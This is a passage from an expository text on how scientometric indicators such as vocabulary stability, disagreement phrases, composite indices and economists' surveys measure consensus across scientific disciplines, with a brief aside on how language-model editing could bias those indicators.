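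The order for rapid discovery was further from what they expected. They concluded that turnover may contribute less to a discipline's reputation than consensus and stability do. But sample size could explain part of the pattern in the social sciences. In the last period, the sample had about 185,000 words from economics and 109,000 from psychology, but fewer than 60,000 each from sociology and political science. A word that appears on average once per sample has about a 37% chance of being absent from any one sample. Rare words will therefore seem to come and go in small samples even if authors use them as often as before.

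Sample size also affects the consensus score, and here it favours the hard sciences. Suppose a sample contains four words, each with a 25% share, so the score is 0. If a larger sample from the same authors includes a fifth word with a 1% share, the score rises to about 0.11, because the rare word adds much more to ln V than to H. Physics contributed about 983,000 words in the last period, about 17 times as many as sociology. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples, which is reassuring, but the safest comparison would use the same number of words from each discipline.

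Words can also have several meanings, as "culture" does in sociology and biology. Evans and colleagues recomputed the scores using pairs of adjacent words, which are less ambiguous. The new scores correlated between .94 and .99 with the originals, so this problem seems minor.

It is harder to check whether shared vocabulary reflects agreement. As with Kedrick and colleagues' map of concepts, authors may use the same words because they are arguing, and a fierce argument on one topic could concentrate a field's vocabulary more than peaceful work on many topics. The three measures correlate across the eight disciplines, with differences in consensus accounting for 95% of the variation in stability and 69% of the variation in rapid discovery. Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that all three reflect paradigm development, but the measures come from the same abstracts, and sample size may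 also affect all three.

### Phrases that signal disagreement

Vocabulary measures can't show whether authors who use the same words agree. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, by Wout Lamers and six colleagues, looked for disagreement directly in the full texts of papers. The data contained about 145 million sentences with citations from nearly 3,000 Elsevier journals.

The team began with 13 signal terms, such as "controversy", "contrary", "debate" and "no consensus". Searching for a signal term alone often finds the wrong sentences, since "contrast" may describe an image and "conflict" a war. They therefore also searched for each term near words from one of four groups (studies, ideas, methods and results). Including the searches for signal terms alone, this made 65 searches.

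For almost every search, two members of the team independently read 50 of the sentences it found and judged whether each expressed a scientific disagreement. They counted a sentence if the author contradicted an earlier paper or only reported that other researchers disagreed. The two readers agreed 85.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. They both accepted about 95% of the sentences with "no consensus". For "contrast", they accepted 20% when it appeared alone and 80% when it appeared near a word for ideas. The team kept the 23 searches in which both readers accepted at least 80% of the sentences.

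| Field | Citing sentences that signal disagreement | About one in every |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% | 160 |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% | 240 |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% | 340 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% | 670 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% | 1,700 |

These rates fit a gradual rise from hard to soft fields better than a simple split between natural and social sciences. The rate in the life and earth sciences is about twice that in the physical sciences and about half that in the social sciences and humanities. Mathematics is at the hard end, where Comte put it, though here it shares a category with computer science. The social sciences and humanities also share a category, so the rates can't separate sociologists from literary scholars, who may treat arguing with earlier work as part of the job.

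False positives probably exaggerate the gap. "Conflict" is a subject of study in sociology and international relations, and one of the papers with the most apparent disagreements was about using classroom debates to teach. The searches also picked up citations to an author called Debat. The readers checked samples from all fields together, so a search could pass the 80% test but be inaccurate in sociology. But even if half the sentences from the social sciences and humanities were false positives and all those from the physical sciences were genuine, the rates would still be about 0.3% and 0.15%.

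Missed disagreements are harder to correct for. Lamers and colleagues chose reliable search phrases over complete coverage, and their overall rate of 0.31% is far below the 2.4% of references that another team classed as negative in an immunology journal. The two definitions differ, but the searches clearly miss a lot. If they found 20% of the disagreements in sociology and 10% in physics, sociology would seem to have twice as much disagreement as physics even if the true rates were equal. Physicists might also settle more of their disputes at conferences, which the searches don't cover.

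Authors used the phrases 2.4 times as often when they cited other people as when they cited themselves, which is some evidence that the phrases express disagreement.

The team also divided the papers into 817 smaller fields. Within each broad category, fields that dealt with social questions tended to have more disagreement. Transport research had the highest rate in mathematics and computer science, and health policy had a high rate in medicine. But some fields with no social content, such as palaeontology and planetary science, had high rates too. Researchers in these fields can't rerun the evolution of the dinosaurs or the formation of a planet, so they argue over incomplete evidence. The difficulty of doing experiments may therefore explain some of the disagreement that seems to come from the complexity of the subject.

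Between 2000 and 2015, the rate in the physical sciences fell from one sentence in 529 to one in 809. Lamers and colleagues suggest that these sciences may have entered a settled period of the kind Kuhn described. They also mention the growth of collaboration, because larger teams have to settle their disagreements before they publish. In that case, the literature would contain fewer disputes even if researchers disagreed as much as ever.

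### Papers written with language models

Evans and colleagues' sample ends in 2011 and Lamers's ends in 2015, so ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, could not have affected either. Anyone who extends these series to the present has to allow for authors who draft or edit their papers with a language model. A model can add or delete a "may", or turn "contrary to Smith" into "extending the work of Smith", without any change in what the author believes.

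If language models write in much the same style for every field, they will make the fields look more alike. Suppose physicists hedge 5 times per 1,000 words and sociologists 15 times, and a model hedges 10 times whatever the subject. If the model writes 40% of the text in both fields, the rates become 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 in physics and 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 in sociology. The gap shrinks from 10 to 6, and sociology seems to have gained consensus while physics has lost it. If sociologists took up the model later than physicists, the two trends would start at different times.

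Vocabulary measures have a similar problem. If a language model repeats the same few words in every abstract, vocabulary becomes more concentrated and Evans's consensus score could rise. Turnover could also rise while authors are adopting the model, because new words replace old ones in abstracts. It could then fall once most authors use the model. This rise and fall could easily be mistaken for a burst of discovery followed by stagnation.

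Comparing fields at a single date avoids the problem only if their authors use models to a similar extent. A researcher could estimate the effect by having a model edit abstracts from before 2022, then recalculating each indicator for each field. But the correction would apply only to that model and those instructions, and authors rarely say which model they used or what they asked it to do.

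## Combining indicators into one ranking

Every indicator described so far has flaws, so some researchers have combined several into a composite index, which gives each field a single score. They hope that the flaws of one indicator will offset those of another.

### How to build an index

A researcher first picks the indicators and gives each a sign: plus if high values should mean more consensus, minus if they should mean less. The sign is an assumption. Recent references, for example, count as a mark of hardness in journals but of softness in textbooks. Because the indicators have different scales, the researcher then replaces each value with a standard score:

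z = (field's value − average across fields) / standard deviation across fields

The composite is the weighted sum of these scores, with the signs applied:

composite = Σ (weight × sign × z)

The table does this for three invented fields, using Price's index (plus) and the rejection rate (minus).

| Field | Price's index | Rejection rate | Signed standard scores | Composite with 70% of weight on Price's index | Composite with 70% of weight on rejection |
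|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | +1, −1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 40% | −1, +1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Field A comes first under one set of weights and last under the other. With equal weights, all three fields tie. We can't call any of these weightings wrong, because nobody has an independent measure of consensus to check them against.

The choice of indicators also affects the weights. Median age of references contains nearly the same information as Price's index, so adding it to the equal-weight version would give the recency of references two-thirds of the weight and move field A into the lead. *Multiple Citation Indicators and Their Composite across Scientific Disciplines* (Ioannidis, Klavans and Boyack, 2016) examines six overlapping measures for individual scientists. A citation to a paper that a scientist wrote alone counts towards total citations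 and towards all three of the measures based on author order. Equal weights for the indicators therefore give that citation more weight than a citation to a co-authored paper, which may be a sensible way to reward sole authors.

Statistical methods can set the weights, but the usual ones favour indicators that correlate strongly with the others, so several near-copies of one measure will dominate the ranking.

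### Simonton's composite

The psychologist Dean Simonton created the best-known composite measure for whole disciplines. In *Psychology's status as a scientific discipline* (2004), he combined seven indicators and then checked the result against five other indicators.

| Indicator | What it measures | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| **In the composite** | | |
| Theories-to-laws ratio | Theories relative to laws in introductory textbooks | − |
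| Consultation rate | How often researchers consult colleagues about their work | − |
| Obsolescence rate | How fast knowledge at the frontier goes out of date | + |
| Graph prominence | Space given to graphs | + |
| Early impact rate | How often young researchers' work has a large impact | + |
| Peer evaluation consensus | Agreement in judgements of colleagues | + |
| Citation concentration | How unequally citations are spread | + |
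| **Used as a check** | | |
| Lecture disfluency | How often lecturers say "uh", "er" or "um" | − |
| Citation immediacy | Preference for recent references | + |
| Anticipation frequency | How often someone else publishes a researcher's result first | + |
| Age at Nobel Prize | How old laureates are when they receive the prize | − |
| Rated hardness | Academics' opinions | + |

Simonton found that the measures reflected a single dimension, which ranked the disciplines in the order physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and sociology. Psychology was much closer to biology than to sociology, and he described biology and psychology as a pair of life sciences clearly separate from the rest.

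The signs given to some indicators are debatable. Simonton treats frequent consultation as a mark of a soft field, presumably because people who are unsure of the standards ask for advice. But Hargens thought physical scientists were more likely to seek informal comments before submitting a paper. The theories-to-laws ratio may depend on when a field named its results. Physics textbooks contain many laws from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, such as Boyle's and Ohm's, while physicists called their most celebrated twentieth-century work quantum theory and the theory of relativity.

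The five indicators outside the composite are a better check than the seven inside it, because an indicator always correlates with a total that includes it. Even if the seven were unrelated, each would correlate at about .38 with their sum. But each check covers at most five disciplines, and the Nobel indicator covers at most three, since there is no Nobel Prize for psychology or sociology.

*Origins of Genius* (2019), a later set of Simonton's lecture slides, lists 13 indicators. Their correlations with the hierarchy range from .64 (anticipation frequency) to .99 (the theories-to-laws ratio, the consultation rate and rated hardness), with a median of .92. If we treat the five disciplines as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about .2 to .99 for a correlation of .92, and about −.6 to .97 for a correlation of .64.

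The agreement between indicators is more persuasive than any one of these correlations. According to the slides, most of the indicators put the disciplines in exactly the predicted order. An indicator that ranked five disciplines at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing that. However, the indicators are not independent. For example, obsolescence and citation immediacy both depend on how quickly researchers stop using old work, and academics who rate a discipline's hardness may be influenced by its use of graphs.

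A high correlation doesn't mean that the disciplines differ much. Cole saw no systematic difference between the natural and social sciences in how far scientists agree about their colleagues, yet the slides give a correlation of .92 between peer evaluation consensus and the hierarchy. These findings can both be right. If the standard deviation of the ratings rose from 0.70 in physics to 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 in the other four disciplines, it would correlate almost perfectly with the hierarchy, but the differences would be too small to matter.

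### How close psychology is to biology

When every indicator puts the disciplines in the same order, the composite will have that order too, whatever positive weights we choose. But the distances between disciplines can change a lot with the weights. Suppose biology scores 10 and sociology 0 on each of two indicators, while psychology scores 9 on the first and 1 on the second. With 80% of the weight on the first indicator, psychology's composite score is 7.4, which is close to biology's. With 80% on the second, it is 2.6, which is closer to sociology's.

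Simonton's finding about psychology concerns how close it is to other fields, so it depends on which indicators he included. His twelve do not include journal rejection rates. In Zuckerman and Merton's figures, psychology's rejection rate is much nearer to sociology's than to biology's, so including this indicator would have moved psychology towards sociology. Hedges found results in psychology and education about as consistent as those in particle physics, and including consistency would have moved psychology the other way. Simonton cites Hedges's paper but has no indicator for the consistency of findings, perhaps because Hedges had data for so few fields.

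### Simonton's later versions

In 2009, *Varieties of (Scientific) Creativity* extended the hierarchy to the humanities and arts and applied it within single disciplines. *Origins of Genius* gives two examples of the extension. Knowledge goes out of date faster in psychology and sociology than in history, and faster in history than in English. Lecturers in psychology and sociology hesitate less than those in political science, who hesitate less than art historians, and English lecturers hesitate most. Within psychology, Simonton separates researchers who model their work on the natural sciences from those whose approach is more subjective and qualitative.

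Simonton (2012), in *Assessing Scientific Creativity*, also tried to define consensus mathematically. Each of the n members of a field gives an idea a creativity score, cᵢ, between 0 and 1. If C is the average score, the amount of disagreement is the variance:

σ² = Σ(cᵢ − C)² / n

He puts this variance near 0 in a high-consensus field and near 1 in a low-consensus one. The upper figure is a mistake, because the variance of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, a maximum reached when half the field gives 0 and the other half gives 1. The definition is still useful for judging how close each indicator comes to measuring the spread of colleagues' judgements. Peer evaluation consensus comes fairly close, while graph area and hesitation in lectures are much less close.

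### Twelve disciplines in one month

Simonton had to collect his figures from studies that used different samples, years and methods. Fanelli and Glänzel's *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* avoided this problem by measuring every indicator on the same sample of 28,893 papers, taken from January 2012 or from the first issue of that year. Of these, 28,477 had reference lists, which contained more than 1.14 million references.

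The journals belonged to 12 categories in Essential Science Indicators and a related index, both run by Thomson Reuters. For the main test, Fanelli and Glänzel arranged ten of them in four groups:

- Physical: space science, physics, chemistry
- Harder biological: molecular biology, biology and biochemistry
- Softer biological: plant and animal sciences, environment and ecology
- Social: psychiatry and psychology, economics and business, general social sciences

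An extended test added mathematics at the hard end and the humanities at the soft end.

| Parameter | Predicted effect of more consensus | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of authors | Higher | Agreement on aims and methods makes collaboration easier |
| Number of pages | Lower | Authors have less to explain and justify |
| Number of references | Lower | Authors need less support for their claims |
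| Share of references to books | Lower | Simpler questions take less space to answer |
| Price's index | Higher | Researchers settle disputes faster and build on the results |
| Diversity of cited sources | Lower | Important work gathers in a few journals |
| Title words per page | Higher | Research questions are clear and specific |
| First-person pronouns | Lower | Authors rely less on personal argument |
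| Number of papers with a shared reference | Lower | Papers cluster around separate problems |
| References shared with each of those papers | Higher | Papers on one problem have the same background |

Fanelli and Glänzel measured diversity with the Shannon index and used bibliographic coupling for the last two rows. Some of the parameters overlap by definition. For example, title words per page partly measures paper length, because a 12-word title gives 2 words per page in a 6-page paper but 0.5 in a 24-page paper.

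On nearly every parameter, the biological sciences fell between the physical and social sciences, with the harder biological group closer to physics. The average number of authors was an exception because it was highest in the harder biological group, although the very largest collaborations followed the predicted order. Pronoun use also fitted that order less well. The use of "I" changed abruptly between the natural and social sciences, as a simple split between them would predict, while biologists used "we" about as often as social scientists did.

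One of the clearest results was that papers in the physical sciences tended to share many references with a few other papers, while papers in the social sciences tended to share a few references with many others. Fanelli and Glänzel took this to mean that physical scientists work on well-defined problems, while social scientists choose their background reading more freely.

But this interpretation depends heavily on the predicted signs. In one hypothetical field, 100 papers form 20 groups of five, and the papers in each group share eight references with each other but none with papers in other groups. In a second field, 100 papers all cite the same classic and share no other references. By Fanelli and Glänzel's signs, the first field is harder, even though it is divided into separate groups. Simonton's composite, however, counts concentrated citations towards hardness, so the shared classic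 would raise the second field's score.

The networks of individual disciplines also had a less regular order than those of the broad groups. Psychology looked less coherent than economics, and plant and animal sciences less coherent than ecology, although economics and ecology are usually thought to study the more complex systems. Fanelli and Glänzel warn that these categories mix pure and applied research.

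### What the combined model did

Fanelli and Glänzel then put the parameters together in an ordinal regression, which predicts an ordered category, in this case the group that a paper comes from. For each boundary i between neighbouring groups, the model is

ln(odds that the paper is on the softer side of i) = aᵢ + Σ bⱼxⱼ

Here xⱼ is the paper's value on parameter j. The constant aᵢ differs between boundaries, but the coefficients bⱼ are the same for all of them. The parameters have different units, so their coefficients are easier to compare when each is converted into the effect of a particular change in its parameter.

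| Change in a paper, with the other parameters held constant | Effect on the odds of a softer group |
|---|---|
| Books rise by 10 percentage points as a share of references | Multiplied by 1.94 |
| Length rises from 9 to 19 pages | Multiplied by 1.86 |
| Number of authors doubles | Multiplied by 0.74 |
| Price's index rises by 10 percentage points | Multiplied by 0.96 |

Price's index was among the weakest predictors, which surprised Fanelli and Glänzel. In the extended test it was even weaker, and the effect of title words per page changed sign.

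In their pilot study of 1,200 papers, Fanelli and Glänzel found that Price's index was one of the strongest predictors. A paper with only recent references had about four times the odds of belonging to a harder group as a paper with none, compared with about 1.5 times in the main test of 2013. The results differ possibly because the pilot calculated the index from journal references alone. Cited books are often old, so an index that includes them overlaps with the share of books, which is already in the model.

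Taken alone, the number of references tended to rise towards the social sciences, as predicted, but once the other parameters were in the combined model, a longer list pointed to a harder field. The pilot had shown the same reversal, so it was probably not an accident of one sample. Fanelli and Glänzel found that the number of references was closely tied to the other parameters, most of which they had calculated from the same reference lists. They therefore used it only to weight the papers, which is a reasonable way to handle overlapping predictors.

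The regression is in effect a composite index with weights chosen to reproduce the hierarchy as closely as possible. It can show that the parameters contain information about the order, but a similar model could also find weights for an order that put biology ahead of physics. A stronger test would compare how well the model fits each of the 12 possible orders of the four groups, counting an order and its reverse as one. The separate results for each parameter are better evidence, because nothing in their calculation forced biology into the middle.

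### Small standard errors

The sample included so many papers that even the coefficient for Price's index was about 14 standard errors from zero. Fanelli and Glänzel calculated that a regression with one predictor had more than a 99.9% chance of detecting an effect that explained only 0.1% of the variation between papers. They therefore advised readers to focus on the order of the groups and the size of the effects, and to pay little attention to statistical significance.

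A standard error estimates how much a result would vary between samples of papers drawn in the same way, so it doesn't reflect a fault that affects every sample. Suppose that social science papers are two pages longer than physics papers only because their journals use larger type. If each group has 7,000 papers and a standard deviation of 8 pages, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14 pages. The two-page difference would be about 15 standard errors from zero, even though it had nothing to do with consensus.

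The number of papers also exaggerates how much evidence there is about disciplines. Papers in the same journal follow the same rules on length and style, and the main test covered only ten disciplines. A rough way to gauge the evidence is to calculate how often biology would fall between the other two groups by chance. For a single parameter, the chance is 1 in 3. For all ten parameters, it is about 1 in 59,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 27 if they contain only three independent pieces of information.

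### Whether the categories build in the answer

Fanelli and Glänzel considered the objection that their test was circular, because the people who designed the journal categories may have believed in a hierarchy. "Social sciences, general" could be a looser collection of journals than "space science", so its papers would have less in common even if sociologists agreed as much as astronomers.

They replied that this might affect comparisons between single disciplines but not between the broad groups, because physical scientists study non-living things and social scientists study human behaviour, whoever draws up the list. They added that an earlier study had found more varied methods within the physical and biological categories than within the social ones, so any flaw in the categories probably made the hierarchy harder to detect.

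The reply is convincing only for some parameters. A paper's length and the diversity of its references don't depend on which other journals are in its category, but shared references do. A group that covers 50 specialties will look less coherent than one that covers five, and an objective definition of "social" doesn't make the groups equally broad.

The choice of parameters is also partly circular. Fanelli and Glänzel chose some of them because earlier studies had shown that they separate the natural from the social sciences, so finding physics and sociology at opposite ends was a weak test. Biology's position was less predictable, though earlier work had already found that some biological disciplines cite books at intermediate rates. A separate question is whether the remaining differences reflect the subject matter or only customs that researchers learn.

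### Later attempts

*Origins of Genius* describes the 2013 results as largely replicating Simonton's hierarchy. This is fair for the order of the physical, biological and social sciences, especially since most of the parameters were new, but not for psychology's place beside biology. Fanelli and Glänzel counted psychology as a social science from the start, and its network of shared references was less coherent than that of economics.

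Evans and colleagues' 2016 study of abstracts also put the natural sciences above the social sciences, but used vocabulary instead of references. Fanelli's 2019 paper *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* replaced the collection of indicators with a single quantity, K, which compares how much information a field's knowledge explains with how much information it requires. The values roughly followed Comte's order. Mathematics was a partial exception, because although its K is probably higher than that of any empirical field, a rescaled version is not. K does not measure agreement between researchers, so it could eventually provide a more independent check on the hierarchy than another count of references. For now, most of the estimates rest on single cases rather than a body of literature and ignore how well a field's results replicate. Fanelli calls the resulting hierarchy "merely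 suggestive".

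## Why economics does not fit the order

A composite index can hide contradictions within a field such as economics, because a hard reading on one indicator cancels a soft reading on another.

| Indicator | Reading for economics | Suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Storer's counts of tables and initials | Medium-hard, with botany and zoology | Fairly hard |
| Agreement between grant reviewers | At least as high as in chemistry and physics | Hard |
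| Stability of vocabulary | Just below mathematics, above biology | Hard |
| Shared references | More coherent than in psychology | Harder than psychology |
| Scholars' map of disciplines | Near accounting | Soft |
| Journal rejection rate, 1967 | 69%, compared with 24% in physics | Soft |
| Positive results | Odds about five times those in space science | Soft |
| Replication rate | 42.5%, the lowest of six social and behavioural disciplines | Soft, but very uncertain |

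The estimate for positive results covers economics and business together, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 10.8. The estimate also depends on the correction for papers with several hypotheses, which made up 47% of the economics and business papers in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*.

### Shared training and a steep ranking

*The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) provides more evidence for ranking economics as a hard field. Economists widely agree on the principles and tools that a PhD student should learn. A 1990 survey found graduate education "amazingly similar" across economics programmes. Economists also rely on textbooks more than other social scientists do, even to teach graduate students. Cole's main evidence that physics has a large core came from textbooks, so in this respect economics resembles a natural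 science.

Economists also agree on who is good. Most economics departments collectively rank their own graduating students before other universities interview them. Sociologists would find this unworkable and objectionable, according to Fourcade and colleagues. A 2003 study by Han compared hiring in seven disciplines, including mathematics, and found that economics had the closest link between the prestige of graduates' departments and where they got jobs.

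Citations in economics are also concentrated in the top journals. Between 2000 and 2009, 40% of the references in the *American Economic Review* went to the top 25 economics journals. The equivalent figures were 22% for the leading sociology journal and 17.5% for the leading political science journal. Sociologists and political scientists cite more books, which explains some of the gap.

### Rejection, length and delay

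The publication process makes economics look soft. In *Nine Facts about Top Journals in Economics*, Card and DellaVigna (2013) studied the five most prestigious journals from 1970 to 2012. They found that the acceptance rate fell from about 15% to 6% and that the average paper grew from 16 pages to 45.5 in a standardized page format. The average had reached 50 pages by 2017, according to Marginal Revolution's *Facts about economics papers* (2018).

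Review is slow as well. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2021), in *Publishing Economics*, compared leading journals in several fields.

| Journals | Current acceptance rate | Average time from submission to acceptance, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 6% | Just over two years |
| Political science and psychology | 10% | Just over one year |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* | 15% | Six months |

The economics acceptance rate is for the top five journals, while the time figure is for four of those and the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. *Nature* and *PNAS* publish short papers from many fields, so they don't represent ordinary physics or biology journals well.

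The history of the top five journals suggests that all this has causes other than low consensus. Reading it as low consensus would imply that economists agree much less than they did in the 1970s. Submissions to these journals rose from 2,800 a year in 1990 to 5,800 in 2011, and the number of articles they published fell from about 400 a year in the late 1970s to about 300. If the journals had accepted 400 of 2,800 papers, the acceptance rate would have been 14%. Doubling the submissions alone would have cut it to 7%, and publishing fewer articles alone would have cut it to 11%. Economics is therefore an exception to the stable rejection rates that Hargens found.

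Ellison (2002), in *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, traced the delays back further. At two of the top journals, the average time from submission to acceptance rose from 6–12 months in the early 1970s to 24–30 months in the late 1990s. Most of the extra time came from more and larger revisions. At the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the average paper went through 0.6 revisions in 1960 and 2.0 in 1997.

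Ellison attributed a couple of months of the slowdown to longer papers with more co-authors, and three or four months to stiffer competition for space in the top journals. He couldn't explain most of the rest, partly because the profession looked much as it had in 1970. He suggested that social norms about revision may have drifted. Psychology, statistics and computer science slowed down similarly, which makes a cause specific to economics less likely. Slow referees explain only part of the delay, since Hadavand and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in delay came from the time authors spent on revisions.

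The three soft signs (rejection, length and delay) are also connected. Card and DellaVigna suspect that longer papers were a major reason the journals published fewer papers, which raised the rejection rate. Longer papers also take longer to review. The three signs therefore provide much less evidence than three independent indicators would. Repeated revision may not even be a soft sign. Referees who demand a long list of extra tests may disagree about what makes a paper convincing, or they may share a very strict standard.

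### Asking economists directly

Since September 2011, the University of Chicago's business school has put statements about economic policy to a panel of distinguished economists, normally one a week. The organisers usually send the panellists a draft of each statement first so that they can point out vague wording. Each panellist then chooses from five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or gives no opinion, and rates their confidence from 1 to 10.

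Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the answers to the first 80 questions. They merged "agree" with "strongly agree", "disagree" with "strongly disagree", and "uncertain" with "no opinion". They counted an answer as dissent only if it was on the opposite side from the consensus. By this definition, 6% of answers were dissenting, and 32 of the 80 questions had no dissent.

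Gordon and Dahl used a generous definition of consensus. Asked whether the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least one percentage point in 2012, 54% of the panellists who answered disagreed and 41% were uncertain. Gordon and Dahl counted this as consensus because nobody agreed. Across all questions, about a quarter of answers were "uncertain". If every question had the average split, two panellists picked at random would give the same answer about 55% of the time and opposite answers about 8% of the time. So economists on the panel rarely contradict each other, but they quite often differ on whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

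Agreement depended strongly on how much research existed. In Gordon and Dahl's regression, panelists were about 23 percentage points less likely to give an uncertain answer, and about 7 points less likely to dissent, on questions with a large academic literature than on questions with none. The most divisive statement was about whether fracking would boost American exports, a subject on which economists had published little. The panel split almost equally among agreement, disagreement and uncertainty.

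The same regression gives some reason for caution about concluding that evidence produces consensus. Uncertainty and dissent were at least as rare on questions that undergraduate price theory could answer as on questions with a large literature. Economists can therefore agree because they learned the same theory, whether or not anyone has tested it on the case in question. Gordon and Dahl also classified the literatures by their own judgement, and they may have been more inclined to call a literature large when its conclusion was familiar.

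They looked for rival schools of thought and found none. Panellists from the same department, or with doctorates from the same university, were no more likely to agree with each other than other pairs were. On questions where a free-market answer was easy to identify, no group consistently gave it. But the panellists came in equal numbers from the top seven departments, so their answers can't show whether economists elsewhere agree with them.

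A broader survey found less agreement. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a reply to Gordon and Dahl, reports that only 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage. On many of the survey's 17 questions, Democratic and Republican voters gave quite different average answers. These questions were about whether government should intervene more, so the answers reflect values as well as beliefs about what a policy would do. The two surveys differ in their questions and their respondents, and either difference could explain the contrast.

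It is also hard to say whether 6% dissent is low compared with other sciences. Collins raised this problem in *Consensus in economics and biology* and offered climate science as a benchmark, where surveys put disagreement about human-caused climate change at 6% or less. That figure concerns one heavily studied proposition, while the panel's figure covers 80 questions, some about events that hadn't happened yet. A fair comparison would require asking physicists or biologists a similar mix of settled and new questions.

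### The same methods, different answers

One explanation for the mixed readings is that economists can share a method and still disagree about the answer. For example, two economists might estimate the effect of raising the minimum wage by 10%, from $10 to $11 an hour, for 100 workers who together earned $1,000 an hour before the increase. Both accept that the percentage change in jobs equals the percentage change in the wage multiplied by a number called the elasticity. One thinks the elasticity is −0.1, so 99 workers keep their jobs and total pay rises to $1,089 an hour. The other thinks it is −1, so 90 keep their jobs and total pay falls to $990. Even if they agreed on −0.1, they might still disagree about whether the gains to 99 people justify the loss to one.

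This would explain why economists differ over policy despite similar training and a stable vocabulary. It fits the panel less well, since the economists on it rarely contradicted each other on well-studied questions.

The method that economists agree on has changed since the 1990s. In the "empirical turn", they moved from formal theory towards estimating cause and effect from data, often with randomised trials. Fourcade and colleagues found that references from five top economics journals to mathematics journals peaked around the mid-1970s and had almost disappeared by about 2010. If mathematics made economics hard, the field should have become softer over this period. But economists kept a strict common standard. An eminent professor told Fourcade that economists used to dismiss an argument by calling it "anecdotal", and now do so by saying that its causal effect is "not identified".

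In principle, the new standard should also help economists agree on findings, because a good trial can settle the size of an effect, which a theoretical model cannot do. There is little sign of this so far. The replication rate was low even though the papers tested appeared well after the turn began, but the sample was small.

### Consensus or control

Pfeffer thought that a small elite imposes much of a field's consensus, and this is most plausible in economics. Fourcade and colleagues report that 72% of the American Economic Association's elected council members came from the top five departments, compared with 20% in the sociologists' association and 12% in the political scientists'. Graduates of the top five economics departments made up 57.6% of authors in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which is edited at Harvard, while graduates of the top five sociology departments made up 35.4%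 of authors in the *American Journal of Sociology*, which is edited at Chicago.

Fourcade and colleagues point out that such figures could reflect more consensus or more control, and that each can strengthen the other. Editors who share a view of good research can enforce it, which leads the next generation to share it too. The best graduates may also be concentrated in a few departments. Ellison found no evidence that more prestigious authors got through review faster, which counts somewhat against simple favouritism. But the elite could still exercise control by choosing the standards that are applied equally to everyone.

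The empirical turn shows that the standards can change while the elite stays in place. Between the late 1970s and 2011–12, the *Journal of Political Economy*'s share of top-five articles fell from about a quarter to less than a tenth, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* became the most cited. Newer papers in theory and econometrics were cited less than older ones. Yet Chicago, Harvard and MIT remained dominant. An elite that only wanted to protect an established doctrine would probably have resisted this change, but economists at these departments may have accepted it easily because they led it. A better test would ask economists in low-ranked departments whether they agree with the Chicago panel's statements. If they dissented much more often than the panel on the well-studied questions, the panel's consensus would look more like the view of an elite than of the field.

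### An average of different kinds of work

Economics also covers several kinds of work. Of 241 articles from three top journals in 2012–13 that Hadavand and colleagues examined, 53% analysed data, 35% were pure theory, and the rest were experiments or econometric theory. Much policy work appears outside these journals.

The indicators sample this mixture differently. A count of positive results includes only papers that explicitly test a hypothesis, so it leaves out most theory. According to Franssen and Wouters, Storer's journals dated from 1926 to 1966, before the empirical turn. The Chicago panel mostly answers questions about policy. Some of the contradictory readings may therefore be correct measurements of different parts of economics.

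A field's average can also change when the mix of papers changes, even if each kind of paper stays the same. Suppose theory papers contain no graphs and graphs fill 15% of the page area in empirical papers. If theory makes up 40% of a journal, its fractional graph area is 9%, which is typical of neither kind of paper. If the share of theory falls to 20%, the figure rises to 12%, and economics seems to become harder although neither kind of paper has changed. Fourcade and colleagues cite evidence that theoretical papers have become less common, so indicators that differ between theory and empirical work could easily have changed for this reason.

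A change in the mixture of work published doesn't explain why economics papers have grown longer, though. Card and DellaVigna found that papers became longer in nearly every field, including theory and econometrics.

### Agreement on methods, findings and people

Each of these explanations accounts for some of the readings, and together they suggest that "consensus" covers at least three kinds of agreement, on methods, on findings, and on whose work is good. Economists seem to agree a lot on methods and on whose work is good. Agreement on findings is high in the Chicago panel when the literature is large, but harder to establish for the profession as a whole.

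In other fields, such as history, scholars can recognise good work without sharing a theory of what it should find. In a 2009 study of panels that awarded interdisciplinary fellowships, Lamont found that economists judged proposals by more uniform standards than other panellists did. Historians came closest to them. They judged historical craftsmanship consistently, although they were more divided along political lines. Yet history journals had the highest rejection rate in Zuckerman and Merton's survey, and historians have no equivalent of price theory.

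A single score for a field combines different kinds of agreement. Vocabulary and graduate training mainly reflect agreement on methods, while hiring, department rankings and reviews of grant proposals mainly reflect agreement about people. Polls on specific propositions measure agreement on findings, but they exist for few fields. An index built from the most easily collected data would therefore place economics high for its common training and agreed rankings, even if economists were evenly divided on how a minimum wage affects employment.

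## Do the indicators measure a field's maturity or the complexity of its subject?

Economists came to share a method without their subject becoming any simpler, so a field's hardness probably depends on more than what it studies. Comte argued that sociology was the least developed science because its subject was complex and it started late. Researchers have since proposed two more factors, the habits that members of a discipline pass on to each other and their shared dependence on instruments, funders or an elite.

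| Explanation | Why some fields agree more | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | They have had longer to settle their foundations | Fields harden with age, and young physical sciences look soft |
| Complexity | Their objects have fewer interacting parts | The order of fields is stable, with soft patches wherever the objects are complex, even inside physics |
| Culture | Members learn the same habits from teachers and colleagues | Habits follow training, and researchers who change subject take them along |
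| Resources | Members rely on the same instruments, funders or leaders | Consensus changes when a new instrument arrives or when money or control changes hands |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, the complexity of a field's subject might limit how much its researchers can agree, while their instruments determine how quickly they reach that limit.

### The case for complexity

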